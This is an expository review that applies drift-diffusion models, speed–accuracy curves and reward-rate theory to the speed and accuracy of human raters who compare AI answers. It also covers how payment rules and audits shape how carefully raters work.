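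### When hurry also lowers ability

In *The Hare and the Tortoise*, Rae, Heathcote and colleagues (2014) tested whether pressure for speed affects only the threshold. In a new brightness experiment, they found that pressure for speed also lowered the quality of the evidence people gathered. Two leading models gave this result, as did a test that relied on neither. The model-based result also held in a memory task and in older data from a task in which people decide whether a string of letters is a word. These findings are stronger evidence than the good fits of models in which only the threshold changes, because those fits do not rule out a change in drift rate too. One plausible explanation is that people who are told to be accurate also try harder.

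The drift rate is therefore better understood as a rater's ability under the conditions of the test. Suppose a manager tells Rater A to hurry, and A's threshold falls from 5 to 2.5. If only the threshold changes, accuracy falls from 88% to 73%. If the drift rate also falls, from 0.2 to 0.15, accuracy falls to 68%. For the same reason, Rater C may gain more accuracy from slowing down than a higher threshold alone would produce.

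Effort can affect the estimates even when no one is told to hurry. Wolgast, Schmidt and Ranger (2020), in *Test-Taking Motivation in Education Students*, fitted a version of the diffusion model to the answers of 275 students at a German university. The students took a practice exam and a test of cognitive ability in random order, with no time limit. On the ability test, both the thresholds and the estimated ability differed with the order, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of higher motivation when that test came first. On the practice exam, which mattered more to the students, the order made no such difference. Estimates for a rater could similarly depend on whether the checked items came at the start or the end of a shift, and on whether the rater cared about them.

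### Why older adults are slower

Research on ageing is the best-known use of the diffusion model to explain why some people are slow. Older adults respond more slowly than young adults in many simple tasks. Diffusion-model studies found that older people were often just more cautious, though psychologists had long attributed the difference to a general decline in mental speed.

*Age differences in diffusion model parameters* (Theisen, Lerche and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis of 25 samples with about 1,500 people, supports that finding and adds to it. The average age was 21 in the young groups and 70 in the older ones. Older adults' thresholds were 0.73 standard deviations higher, and their non-decision times were 1.67 standard deviations longer. Their drift rates were 0.61 standard deviations lower in perceptual tasks and 0.33 lower in memory tasks, but 0.62 higher when they had to tell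 words from non-words. The results varied considerably between studies, and all three parameters showed signs of publication bias.

Caution is therefore one of several causes of older people's slower responses, along with slower perception and movement. We can't tell from the figures which adds more time, because each gives the difference between age groups relative to how much that parameter varies among individuals. A delay of a fraction of a second in pressing a key would hardly matter to someone who reads for a minute. The drift rates are more useful to a rating project, because a rule that drops the slowest raters would tend to remove older people, including some who gather evidence from words faster than their younger colleagues. But that advantage may not carry over to judging two long answers, which is much harder than recognising a word.

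### What a project would need to know

The estimates suggest a different response to each kind of weak rater. A rater with a low threshold and a good drift rate needs a reason to slow down. With a threshold of 5 instead of 2.5, Rater C would perform exactly like Rater A. Slowing Rater B down would add too much time for the accuracy gained, since doubling the threshold to 20 would raise accuracy from 88% to 98% but take 193 seconds a pair instead of 76. B would benefit more from working on familiar subjects, or from training that raised the drift rate. A mortgage adviser who struggles with medical answers may have a high drift rate on loans, so a project should estimate ability separately for each subject where it has enough data. For a rater like F, the project should check the software first.

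To make these estimates, a project would have to log every answer with its response time, the pair being rated and its place in the session. Recording when raters leave the page would also help, since one break affected Rater D's results. Most importantly, the project needs correct answers for some items. Without them, it can measure only how often raters agree, and raters may agree on a wrong answer. When an item has no correct answer, the drift rate reflects both the strength of the rater's preference and the rater's ability.

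A project can add an error to a sound answer to create a pair in which the better answer is known. For example, it could take a sound answer about repaying a mortgage, change the early-repayment penalty, and pair the altered version with the original. The resulting estimate would reflect a rater's ability to spot that kind of error, which may differ from their ability to judge tone or completeness.

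Raters also need to judge comparable items for their estimates to be comparable. If Rater A judged a mixture of hard and easy pairs, with drift rates of 0.1 and 0.3, EZ-diffusion would estimate a drift rate of 0.17 instead of the average of 0.2. A colleague of equal ability who judged only pairs of medium difficulty would appear better. Assigning the checked pairs at random would reduce this problem, and giving every rater the same pairs would remove it.

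Almost all the evidence for these parameters comes from much quicker decisions, so a project should check a diagnosis before acting on it. The model predicts that Rater C would be right 88% of the time if made to spend about 19 seconds on each pair. If C's accuracy stayed near 73%, the problem would be something other than haste, such as knowing too little about the subject for more reading to help.

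## Measuring accuracy at imposed times with deadlines and response signals

The direct way to test whether Rater C is merely hasty is to control when C answers. Psychologists do this by varying the time allowed and measuring accuracy at each setting. Plotting accuracy against time allowed gives a curve called the speed–accuracy function. Drawing this curve requires no assumption about thresholds, so it can also help check the diffusion model's estimates of ability and caution.

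### Who decides when to answer

In a free-response task, people answer when they are ready. Each person therefore supplies one point on the speed–accuracy curve, and its position depends on how cautious they are.

Under a deadline, people know in advance how long they have and must answer before the time runs out. Experimenters usually keep one deadline for a whole block of trials. Heitz considers three deadlines enough to describe the curve, though many studies use five to eight. A verifier who knows she has one minute can prepare by settling for weaker evidence or turning straight to the conclusion. She can also answer after 40 seconds if she finds an error. Her accuracy therefore reflects a complete decision made to a lower standard.

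A response signal is a tone or other cue that comes at an unpredictable moment, when the person must answer at once. A verifier who doesn't know whether the tone will sound after ten seconds or five minutes has to start every item in the same way. If it sounds early, it interrupts her, and she has to answer from the evidence she has so far. Only this design samples unfinished processing, and only when the signal comes early enough. Heitz points out that with a late signal, a person may have already decided and be waiting for the cue.

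Reed introduced the method in 1973 to test the theory that people merely mix quick guesses with considered answers. Participants could respond only when the display disappeared, which ruled out quick guesses, yet their accuracy still rose with time. Dosher soon used response signals to study how people retrieve sentences from memory. In 1977 Wickelgren argued generally for measuring the whole speed–accuracy curve, because two conditions with different average response times may differ only in how cautious people chose to be.

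Meyer and Irwin, in *The Dynamics of Cognition and Action*, describe a compromise in which people answer when they are ready unless a signal comes first. They treat an interrupted answer as the result of a race between the normal decision and a guess based on partial evidence. This lets them estimate how much a person knows at each moment. The method would suit rating work because raters would judge most items as usual.

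### The curve and its three parameters

Foraker, Cunnings and Martin (2023), in *Speed-accuracy trade-off modelling and its interface with experimental syntax*, give the standard equation for the curve:

d′(t) = λ(1 − exp(−β(t − δ))) for t > δ, and 0 before then.

δ is the time at which accuracy first rises above chance, β is the rate at which it then rises, and λ is the limit it approaches as time increases. After δ, the gap between accuracy and λ shrinks by 63% every 1/β seconds.

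For a verifier with λ = 2, δ = 20 seconds and 1/β = 60 seconds, d′ at one minute is 2 × (1 − exp(−40/60)), or about 0.97, because 40 seconds have passed since δ. At three minutes, d′ is 2 × (1 − exp(−160/60)), or about 1.86. The table converts d′ into correct verdicts for an unbiased verifier who sees equal numbers of sound and flawed answers.

| Time allowed | d′ | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
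| 20 s | 0 | 50% |
| 60 s | 0.97 | 69% |
| 120 s | 1.62 | 79% |
| 180 s | 1.86 | 82% |
| 240 s | 1.95 | 84% |
| No limit | 2 | 84% |

The fourth minute adds only about one percentage point of accuracy. So near the ceiling, two verifiers can have almost the same error rate even though one takes much longer, and it is hard to tell from error rates alone that one is more cautious.

A project also cannot avoid measuring the curve by combining speed and accuracy into one score. The verifier in the table gives 0.69 correct verdicts a minute with a one-minute limit but 0.27 with a three-minute limit, although her ability is the same. Vandierendonck (2021) tested five combined scores on simulated data in *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present*. When the diffusion model generated the data, every score changed with the simulated person's caution.

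Measuring the whole speed–accuracy curve can reveal differences that a comparison at one generous time limit would miss. Heitz and Engle asked people with high and low working-memory capacity to name the middle letter in strings such as HHSHH, with deadlines from 0.2 to 0.7 seconds. Both groups began to perform above chance at about the same time and reached about the same maximum accuracy, but accuracy rose faster in the high-capacity group.

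The simplest diffusion model doesn't produce the ceiling. If a signal interrupts the running total before it reaches a threshold, and the person chooses whichever answer is ahead, d′ equals 2v√t and grows without limit. A drift rate v of 0.1 gives a d′ of 2 after 100 seconds and 4 after 400. A ceiling appears once the drift rate varies from item to item, as Ratcliff proposed. If the drift rate averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, d′ can never exceed 2, because the drift is towards the wrong answer on about 16% of items. On those items, more reading makes the verifier more confident in the wrong answer. A verifier with a low ceiling therefore needs more knowledge or better tools, and extra time would be wasted.

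### Response signals and sentence comprehension

The response-signal work closest to reading is Brian McElree's research on sentences, which Foraker and colleagues review. In an experiment published in 2000, people judged whether sentences such as "This was the book that the editor admired" were acceptable. The unacceptable versions ended in a verb such as "amused", which makes no sense with a book as its object. To judge the verb, a reader has to recall the book from the start of the sentence. McElree put up to two extra clauses, such as "who the receptionist married", between the book and the verb. He signalled for an answer at one of six times, from 0.05 to 3 seconds after the last verb appeared.

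Adding clauses lowered the highest accuracy readers reached but did not change when accuracy began to rise above chance or how fast it rose. If readers searched back through the sentence one item at a time, a greater distance between the noun and the verb should have delayed the rise. McElree concluded that readers use the verb to retrieve the earlier noun directly by its content, though retrieval fails more often when there is more material in between.

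*Memory structures that subserve sentence comprehension* (McElree, Foraker and Dyer, 2003) found the same pattern in three experiments with other kinds of sentence. Processing was exceptionally fast when a verb immediately followed its subject, presumably because the subject was still at the centre of attention. *Poor readers' retrieval mechanism* also reports one speed for adjacent words and a single slower speed for all greater distances. Ordinary response times could not have shown this because they mix the time a process takes with the quality of the information available to it, as *Retrieval cues and syntactic ambiguity resolution* (Martin and McElree, 2018) explains.

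A lower ceiling may mean that readers fail to recall the noun, or that they recall it but find the longer sentence odd. Foraker and colleagues accept that only carefully matched sentences can separate these explanations. Critics also object that participants may develop special strategies, because each one judges every version of each sentence over several days. Foraker and colleagues reply that eye-tracking studies of reading have given similar results.

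The larger problem in applying these results to raters is the time scale. Lewis, Vasishth and Van Dyke (2006) put the time for one such retrieval at about 80 to 90 milliseconds. McElree's signals also came after readers had seen the rest of the sentence, so his curves describe the seconds after reading, not the time spent reading. The results do suggest the hypothesis that a reader may miss a contradiction between the first and last paragraphs of a long answer because the first doesn't come to mind, and that pausing longer at the end would not help unless the reader went back to the first paragraph.

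### Error–time curves for crowd work

In *Measuring Crowdsourcing Effort with Error-Time Curves*, Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein (2015) applied imposed times to paid online work to measure the effort a small job requires, so that the people posting it could set a fair price. The time workers normally take is a poor guide, since some rush and others leave the page. They chose ten common kinds of task, from a yes-or-no question about an image to a web search for a fact. The task closest to a verifier's work was finding a spelling mistake in a sentence. Across all their studies, 470 workers completed more than 44,000 tasks.

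In the main experiment, each worker did five of the ten kinds of task, with seven time limits and with no limit. The page showed a countdown and stopped accepting input when it reached zero. Workers could see how long they had, so these were deadlines and not response signals. Incomplete answers counted as errors, so slow typing could look like poor judgement.

Cheng and colleagues plotted the error rate against the time limit for each kind of task. They rescaled the errors to run from 1 down to 0, fitted an S-shaped curve, and used the area under the curve as the measure of effort. The area was 1.6 seconds for yes-or-no questions, 3.9 for finding a spelling mistake and 11.7 for web searches. The ranking of the ten tasks by area had a correlation of 0.87 with the workers' own ranking by effort, the highest of any measure the researchers tried.

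If one measures error as the share of the ceiling λ that d′ has yet to reach, the area is exactly δ + 1/β, or 80 seconds for the verifier in the earlier example. This doesn't depend on λ. As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, a task that people do badly at any speed can therefore have a small area. On this measure, checking a proof beyond the verifier's understanding could appear to take little effort.

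To set a price, they found the time limit at which the rescaled error fell to 10% and multiplied it by an hourly wage. For finding a spelling mistake, the limit was 5.5 seconds, which is worth 1.8 cents at $12 an hour. Workers with no limit took 10.9 seconds on average. At 1.8 cents a sentence, someone working at that pace would earn about $6 an hour. The price is fair only if workers can keep up the faster pace, and a short experiment with a countdown cannot establish that.

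The researchers also estimated a market price for each task. They offered 10 cents for varying numbers of questions and found the largest number that more than 90% of the workers who viewed the offer would accept. This method gave several tasks the same price and matched the workers' ranking less well, with a correlation of 0.66. Measuring an error–time curve was also cheaper, at under $5 for ten workers on a two-cent task.

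Two variations are particularly relevant to judging AI answers. In one, Cheng and colleagues hid the material when time ran out but let workers take as long as they liked to respond. Workers needed to see a sentence for 2.2 seconds to reach the 10% error level for spelling mistakes, compared with 5.5 seconds when the limit included the response. In the other, the researchers compared each timed answer with the same worker's later untimed answer instead of with a correct answer. When workers chose which action an image showed, the two answers differed 82% of the time at half a second and 3% at five seconds. A project could compare raters' timed and untimed preferences in the same way.

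Some projects may prefer to accept the errors that come with speed. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) pushed workers on simple labelling tasks to a pace at which errors were expected, then corrected for them statistically. This approach would be riskier with long answers if hurried readers all missed the same mistake near the end, because combining their verdicts would not reveal it.

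### How a deadline can change the decision

A deadline can cause the guessing that an experiment seems to reveal. In the early 1970s, Yellott gave people a simple colour task with strict deadlines, and the results fitted the theory that people mix guesses with considered answers. Heitz suggests the task was so easy that people had to start guessing to answer in time. The theory did not fit the results of Swensson's harder task.

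People who know the deadline may also accept less evidence as it approaches, or switch to a simpler rule, such as choosing the answer with the clearer opening. The measured curve then combines points from different ways of deciding, so it may not show how accuracy grows over time under any one of them.

Response signals avoid much of this preparation, but listening for the signal takes attention. Heitz reports that when the same people did the same task with both methods, the results agreed surprisingly well, though performance was somewhat lower with signals. Those decisions took less than a second. The results could differ much more for long answers, because a reader with a one-minute deadline has time to change what to read and in what order.

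### Running the method on AI answers

A project could start with 600 AI answers that specialists have checked and plant one error in half of them, such as a wrong early-repayment penalty. Verifiers would read each answer until a signal came after 15, 30, 60, 120, 180 or 300 seconds, chosen at random. The text would then disappear, and they would have to say at once whether it contained an error. McElree's participants saw both versions of an item, but each verifier should see only one version of an answer, because the changed figure would otherwise stand out.

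With 50 sound and 50 flawed answers at each signal time, the standard error of d′ is about 0.26 when d′ is near 1. Reading the 600 answers would take one verifier nearly 20 hours, or 20 verifiers about an hour each. That much reading is practical for measuring a kind of task but not for diagnosing every individual. Pooling verifiers also hides differences between them, which is why Foraker and colleagues insist on fitting each person's curve separately.

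A quicker version would ask for several verdicts on the same answer. In *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction*, participants heard 18 tones at intervals of a quarter of a second and judged at each one whether a test word had occurred in the sentence they had just read. If verifiers gave a verdict at all six times on each of 100 answers, the project would collect the same number of verdicts in a little over eight hours. However, people may stick to a verdict they have already given.

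For Rater C, a single imposed time may be enough. The 88% accuracy predicted for C at an average of 19 seconds assumes that C can spend longer on close pairs. If a signal ended every pair at exactly 19 seconds, the model would predict 81%, and C would need about 35 seconds on every pair to reach 88%. A test with 100 pairs at 35 seconds would take about an hour. But C may decide after six seconds and then wait for the signal. Accuracy would then stay at 73%, even though haste was the cause of C's low accuracy. Rewarding accuracy would give C a reason to keep reading.

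The position of each planted error also matters. Suppose a verifier reads 240 words a minute, rejects 80% of flawed answers after reaching the error, and rejects 10% of all other answers. If the errors are spread evenly through 600-word answers, she will have reached 40% of them after one minute and will reject 38% of the flawed answers. Her d′ is then 0.98, almost the same as in the earlier example, where accuracy rose smoothly. But here she has no evidence of an error until she reaches it, and then she gets nearly all of it at once. Plotting a separate curve for errors in each quarter of the text would show this difference. If δ is later for errors that appear later in the text, it mainly measures reading speed.

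## How much care pays under different payment rules

Rater C's low threshold may reflect how the project pays rather than temperament. If a project pays the same for every answer, someone who decides in six seconds earns more in an hour than someone who takes a minute. One can use the drift-diffusion model to calculate which threshold would earn a rater the most under a given payment rule.

Gold and Shadlen (2002), in *Banburismus and the Brain*, proposed that people end a decision at the threshold that maximises their reward rate, the average reward per unit of time over a run of decisions. Spending longer on one item leaves less time for the others, so a person can lose rewards by being too careful as well as too hasty.

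### The threshold that earns the most

Suppose a rater earns one unit for each correct answer and nothing for an error. Let P be the rater's accuracy, t the mean decision time, and G the fixed time per item, which includes loading the page, filling in the form and the non-decision time. Then

reward rate = P / (t + G).

A higher threshold b increases both P and t. Raising it pays as long as each extra second of deciding adds more to P than the rater already earns per second. Returns diminish, so at some point it stops paying. Putting the model's formulas for accuracy and time into the reward rate gives the condition for that point, which Bogacz and colleagues derived in 2006:

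exp(2bv) + 2bv = 1 + 2v²G.

The left side rises steadily with b, so only one threshold satisfies the equation for a given drift rate v and fixed time G.

The best threshold rises with the fixed time per item, G. For a rater with a drift rate of 0.1, it is 1.4 (57% accuracy) when G is 30 seconds, 4.6 (71%) when G is two minutes and 11.8 (91%) when G is ten minutes. When every item already takes ten minutes, another minute of thought adds little to the total time.

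If the system locks the rater out for d seconds after each wrong answer, the average time per correct answer is (t + G + d)/P − d. Subtracting the constant d does not change which threshold makes this time shortest, so the best threshold is the same as if the delay followed every answer. A rater with 30 seconds of fixed time and a 90-second lockout after errors should be as careful as one with two minutes of fixed time and no lockout.

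The best decision time is longest for moderately hard pairs. With 30 seconds of fixed time, the best policy takes two seconds on very easy pairs (v = 1) and gives 98% accuracy. It takes nearly six seconds on moderately hard pairs (v = 0.3) and gives 83%, and two seconds on hard ones (v = 0.1) and gives 57%. Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, show that the best decision time peaks at an error rate of about 18%, where it is about a fifth of the fixed time. A rater who has 30 seconds of fixed time and is paid only for correct answers should therefore never average more than about six seconds of deciding, whatever the difficulty.

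When an item is almost impossible to judge, a rater does better to guess immediately. At a drift rate of 0.01, a rater would need 405 seconds on average to reach 60% accuracy, which is only 10 percentage points better than guessing. A rater who guessed would complete more than 13 items in that time and get nearly seven right.

A rater with a fixed threshold takes longest over hopeless pairs instead of guessing at once. To guess at once, the rater has to know in advance which pairs are hopeless, but in a queue that mixes easy and hard pairs, the rater finds this out only while reading.

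### One rater under three rules

The rater with a drift rate of 0.1 and 30 seconds of fixed time per item could be paid under one of three rules. The first pays one unit for every answer, the second pays one unit only for a correct answer, and the third pays one unit for a correct answer and deducts one for an error.

| Payment rule | Best threshold | Accuracy | Decision time | Correct per hour | Wrong per hour |
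|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer earns 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 s | 60 | 60 |
| Only correct answers earn 1 | 1.4 | 57% | 1.9 s | 64 | 49 |
| Correct earns 1, error costs 1 | 5.2 | 74% | 25 s | 48 | 17 |

Under the first rule, the reward rate is 1/(t + G), which does not include accuracy, so any time spent deciding lowers it. The second result comes from the equation above. Under the third rule, the reward rate is (2P − 1)/(t + G), and the best threshold satisfies sinh(bv) = v√G, where sinh x is half of eˣ − e⁻ˣ.

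Refusing to pay for errors improves the rater's work only a little. A guess takes no time and is right half the time, so only 1.9 seconds of thought are worth adding. The project gets four more correct answers an hour, and a reward model trained on the choices would learn a reward difference of only 0.28. The third rule's penalty for errors reduces the average pay for guessing to zero and raises the learned difference to 1.05. For 90% accuracy to be the rater's best policy, the penalty for an error would have to be 2.6 times the pay for a correct answer. The rater would then spend 88 seconds deciding.

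A penalty does not justify spending a long time on a hopeless pair when the rest of the queue is ordinary. Under the third rule, guessing on such a pair earns nothing on average, but studying it at length earns almost nothing either, and the same time spent on the other pairs would earn 31 units an hour. Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer (2014), in *Learning to maximize reward rate*, make the general point that when a session mixes several kinds of item, the best threshold for each kind depends on what the others pay.

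These calculations penalize reading only for the time it takes. *A theoretical analysis of the reward rate optimality of collapsing decision criteria* (2019) defines reward rate more broadly and also subtracts a penalty for gathering evidence. For a rater, that penalty could be the effort of following a dull or difficult answer, and it would lower the best threshold under the second and third rules.

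### Whether people find the best threshold

Many experiments ask people to be "as fast and accurate as possible". *Time-varying decision boundaries* (2017) points out that this instruction leaves unclear what people are trying to maximise. Tests of the theory therefore define the reward, usually by offering money or points for correct answers and nothing for errors.

In 2009, Patrick Simen and colleagues ran what Khodadadi and colleagues believe was the first such test with people. Nine participants judged moving dots in four-minute blocks, with gaps of 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds between an answer and the next display. They raised their thresholds when the gap was longer, as the theory predicts. According to a summary in *Optimal or not; depends on the task* (Evans, Bennett and Brown, 2018), the participants came close to the best threshold at the longest gap and were too cautious at the shorter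 ones.

The 2010 study by Bogacz and colleagues used the same gaps and added a condition with an extra 1.5-second delay after errors. Twenty people judged moving dots, and another 60 judged whether asterisks filled more or less than half of a grid. Each correct answer earned one cent, and the highest earner in every group of 20 won $100. Longer gaps again made people slower and more accurate. Their thresholds were too high on average, and some of the lowest earners took about ten times as long to decide as the other participants.

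The top 30% of earners matched the predicted relation between decision time and error rate almost exactly. This supports the diffusion model less strongly than it may seem, because people who happen to choose the best threshold will tend to earn the most, but it does show that the model's prediction of the best threshold is about right. In some blocks of the asterisk task, a few participants held down one key, which gave a response time of zero and an accuracy near 50%, until the researchers made everyone release the keys between answers.

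Practice brings people closer to the decision times that earn the most. In *Acquisition of decision making criteria* (Balci, Simen and colleagues, 2010), 17 people judged moving dots for 13 to 15 daily sessions at two cents per correct answer. They were too slow at first, but after about five sessions their decision times were close to the best ones on the three easier difficulty levels, where they earned about 98% of the maximum possible reward. They became faster without becoming less accurate because their drift rates rose as their thresholds fell.

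In some blocks, the displays had no net motion, so the best policy was to guess at once. Nobody had told participants that such blocks existed, and they never learned to do this. They kept looking and earned only 78% of what they could have. A rater who assumes that one of two answers must be better could waste time in the same way.

In 2010, Starns and Ratcliff found that young adults came close to the best threshold, while older adults were further above it. Evans and colleagues report that in a second study, in 2012, young adults were too cautious in most conditions and older adults were too cautious in all of them. Older adults also show higher thresholds in other experiments.

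Evans and colleagues suspected that the experiments had made people look too cautious. When the gaps between displays are a second or less, the best threshold is so low that almost anyone would exceed it. They gave 80 students a slower task, in which the next display came 0.8 seconds after a correct answer and 2.6 seconds after an error. In the second half of the session, the average threshold was about right. Of the 79 students they analysed, 24 were too cautious, 24 were too hasty and 21 were close to the best threshold. The other ten fitted none of these descriptions well.

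This could mean that people adapt well when given time, or that they bring much the same caution to every task and this one happened to suit it. *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate* (Taylor, Brown and Evans, 2025) offers some support for the second reading. In its three experiments, every group of students, who took part for course credit, was more cautious than the best policy. The excess was largest in the third experiment, which removed the extra delay after errors and so lowered the best threshold.

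However, those results probably understate haste, because the researchers excluded the 91 of their 434 recruited students who scored below 60%. Some of the 91 may have found the displays too hard, but the rule would also have removed anyone who rushed through by guessing. Course credit that does not depend on accuracy is close to the first payment rule in the table, so these students' behaviour would be the most informative about raters on per-item pay.

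Other studies suggest that people adapt better. In *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making*, Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues (2015) reanalysed data from a task in which people combined information from several senses, and found that their reward rates were near-optimal. *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* (2021) reports that larger penalties for errors raised people's thresholds, as the theory predicts. Larger rewards lowered the thresholds and raised the drift rate, so people seem to have worked harder as well as faster when they could earn more money.

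### Why people are often too careful

The simplest explanation is that people dislike making mistakes even when mistakes cost them nothing. Bogacz and colleagues estimated the penalty for errors that would make their participants' behaviour optimal. For the middle 60% of earners, it was about half the reward for a correct answer. A rater who disliked errors that much under the second payment rule would do best with a threshold of 3 instead of 1.4, and would be right 65% of the time. In the experiment by Balci and colleagues, the estimated penalty shrank with practice until it was indistinguishable from zero on the easier displays. People may therefore dislike errors most when a task is new.

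Another possibility is that people cannot judge time well enough to find the best threshold. Someone unsure where it lies should aim high, because setting it too low usually costs more than setting it too high by the same amount. Under the third payment rule, a threshold 50% above the best one costs the rater 8% of earnings, and one 50% below costs 20%.

Balci and colleagues tested this by asking participants to reproduce a one-second interval. Those whose timing was less consistent also strayed further from the best decision times, and timing consistency alone accounted for 45% of the variation in how far people strayed. That figure is imprecise because the study had only 17 participants. Participants' estimated dislike of errors predicted the deviations even better, but the researchers had calculated it from those same deviations, so we can't tell from this comparison which explanation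 is right.

The reward rate is also quite flat near its peak. Under the second payment rule, any threshold from 0.7 to 2.1 earns at least 98% of the maximum, and few people would notice the difference. This explains why mistakes persist, but not why they are mostly on the cautious side. Thresholds far above this range still reduce earnings substantially. A rater who kept a threshold of 10 under the same rule would be right 88% of the time but would earn 30 units an hour instead of 64.

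People may also not know that they could earn more by speeding up. Taylor and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which specific advice on how to adjust brought participants close to the best threshold, although they remained slightly too cautious. Because the advice helped, ignorance is probably part of the cause.

### A simulation of crowd workers

Paid online work differs from these experiments in that workers can choose between tasks, and a careless answer can lose the worker future work. Hedderich and Oulasvirta (2024), in *Explaining crowdworker behaviour through computational rationality*, modelled both with a simulated worker. It selects one of several tasks and answers each question either diligently or negligently, which is faster but usually produces a wrong answer. They trained it with reinforcement learning to maximise its income plus its enjoyment of interesting questions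 within a limited time.

With no checks on quality, the trained worker answered nearly every question negligently. It earned 120 units per session, compared with 49 when a reputation system forced it to be diligent. In a setup with checks, a tenth of the questions were hidden tests with known answers. Three wrong answers on these tests barred the worker from a task, and each wrong answer also lowered a reputation score used in other tasks. With these checks, the worker answered most questions diligently. In some sessions it became careless again near the end, when its reputation no longer mattered.

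In one variation, a simpler simulated worker that considered only its next reward kept cheating despite the tests, so the deterrent depends on workers looking ahead. In another, tests could bar a worker from one task, but no reputation carried over to others. Cheating then increased with the number of tasks available, because a worker with many alternatives loses little by being barred from one.

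A very high minimum reputation reduced the number of correct answers the project received, because it shut out diligent workers who had made a few honest mistakes.

Hedderich and Oulasvirta checked only whether the simulation's effects went in the same direction as published findings, so the simulation cannot predict how many real workers would cheat. The simulated worker also has no dislike of errors and can choose between only two levels of effort, whereas the diffusion model has a continuous threshold. Real workers seem to be more scrupulous. In one translation project the researchers cite, the organisers suspected about a quarter of the workers of cheating, either by submitting worthless text or by using machine translation.

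### What per-item pay does to a rater

In theory, a rater paid per item should answer immediately if they care only about money, can use the time saved to do more paid items, and face no consequences for errors. If the supply of items is limited, answering faster earns no extra money, although the rater may still want to finish early. The paid experiments do not show how people behave under per-item pay, since none paid for wrong answers.

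To include the consequences of errors, suppose each item pays one unit and each error costs the rater k units on average. The reward rate is then (1 − k(1 − P))/(t + G). When k is 1, this is the same as paying only for correct answers, and when k is 2, it is the same as the third rule. For the rater in the table, the accuracy that maximizes the reward rate is therefore 57% when an error costs one item's pay and 74% when it costs two. It rises to 90% when an error costs 3.6 items' pay.

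An audit imposes this cost only on the errors it catches. If a project checks one item in ten, the deduction for a caught error has to equal the pay for 10 items to bring the rater to 57% accuracy, 20 items to reach 74% and 36 to reach 90%. Thirty-six items take about 70 minutes at the pace that 90% accuracy requires. Losing several weeks of future work could easily outweigh that, so the risk to a rater's reputation can be a stronger deterrent than a deduction from pay. But this works only if the rater expects more work from the project and the auditor knows the right answer. When two answers differ only in tone or style, the auditor may have no right answer to check against.

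Conscience works the same way in the calculation, as a penalty the rater feels for each error. If raters on per-item pay felt an error as a loss of half an item's pay, similar to the estimate for the middle earners in the 2010 experiment, the best accuracy would be only 52%. But that estimate comes from one-cent judgements about dots and asterisks, and a rater who thinks a wrong answer about a mortgage could hurt someone may feel a much larger loss. The effect depends on the size of the felt loss relative to the pay, so if a project raised the pay per item and changed nothing else, raters would be more tempted to rush.

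## Thresholds that fall during a long decision

In the calculations so far, the threshold is fixed, so raters demand as much evidence after five minutes as after five seconds and take longest over hopeless pairs. A rater could save time by accepting weaker evidence as the decision goes on. In the model this is a falling threshold, known in the literature as a collapsing bound.

### What a long wait reveals

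Suppose that half the pairs in a queue have a clear winner, with a drift rate of 0.2, and that the other half are equally good answers, with a drift rate of zero. The rater does not know which kind of pair is on the screen. If the total of evidence stands at x after t seconds, the odds that the pair has a clear winner are

cosh(0.2x) exp(−0.02t) to 1.

The function cosh equals 1 at zero and grows in both directions, so a large lead for either answer suggests a clear winner. The other factor shrinks with time. If the total is at zero, the chance of a clear winner falls from 50% at the start to 23% after one minute, 8% after two and 3% after three. Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, show that this kind of inference depends only on the total and the elapsed time, not on the thresholds the person has been using.

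At the start, continuing to a threshold of 10 takes 74 seconds on average and makes a right answer 24 percentage points more likely than guessing would, counting either choice on an equal pair as right half the time. If the evidence total is at zero after three minutes, continuing takes another 99 seconds on average and adds about one percentage point. But if the rater knew that every pair had a drift rate of 0.2, a total of zero after three minutes would only mean bad luck. The rater would be in the same position as at the start, so the threshold should stay where it was.

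Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, used dynamic programming to find the best policy for perceptual choices. This method compares the value of answering now with that of continuing, for every combination of evidence and elapsed time. As Kira and colleagues explain the result, the threshold that maximises reward rate falls over time when people do not know the difficulty beforehand, because a decision that is still open probably rests on unreliable evidence.

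In *Of monkeys and men*, Boehm, Hawkins and colleagues (2015) point out that the human participants in the 2012 work earned the same however well they did. A good fit to their choices therefore doesn't show that they were maximising reward. Boehm and colleagues add that a falling threshold may bring only slightly more reward than a fixed one.

### Preferences and deadlines

A rater who wants the better answer, and not just a correct verdict, has a further reason to stop deliberating. Two answers that are hard to tell apart are probably about equally good, so choosing the worse one does little harm.

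Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, an early version of an article published in 2018, compare two people who pay the same cost for every second of thought. One knows how much better the better option is, but not which option it is, and should keep a constant threshold. The other must also learn the size of the gap, and expects values to follow a bell curve. This person's best threshold falls towards zero, eventually in proportion to 1/t. In the units of the reading example, a close approximation is

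b(t) = b(0) / (1 + s²t),

where s is the standard deviation of the drift rate across pairs. The starting threshold b(0) is higher when options vary more in value and lower when time costs more. People should therefore start out more cautious about apartments than about lunch. With s at 0.1, the threshold halves in the first 100 seconds. A rater who starts at 20 should accept 10 at that point and 5 after five minutes.

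*Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019) extends the analysis to people who choose which option to examine, as a rater does with two texts. It finds that they should begin with the option they are less sure about, and that earlier choices are still at least as accurate as later ones. *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making* also derives thresholds that change with time, but shows that the best policy can differ from the drift-diffusion model when value is not proportional to reward.

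The best threshold depends on the penalty for each extra second of thought. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that any threshold path, rising or falling, would be optimal under some pattern of these penalties. Evidence that people's thresholds fall or stay fixed therefore does not show whether people stop at the best moment.

A deadline is a reason to lower the threshold even when the difficulty is known, because a guess made before the deadline is right half the time and a late answer earns nothing. Frazier and Yu showed in 2008 that the threshold should drop as the deadline approaches, according to *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (Karşılar, Simen and colleagues, 2014). The drop should begin earlier if the deadline is shorter or if the person is worse at judging time and so needs a wider safety margin.

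### Why later answers should be less accurate

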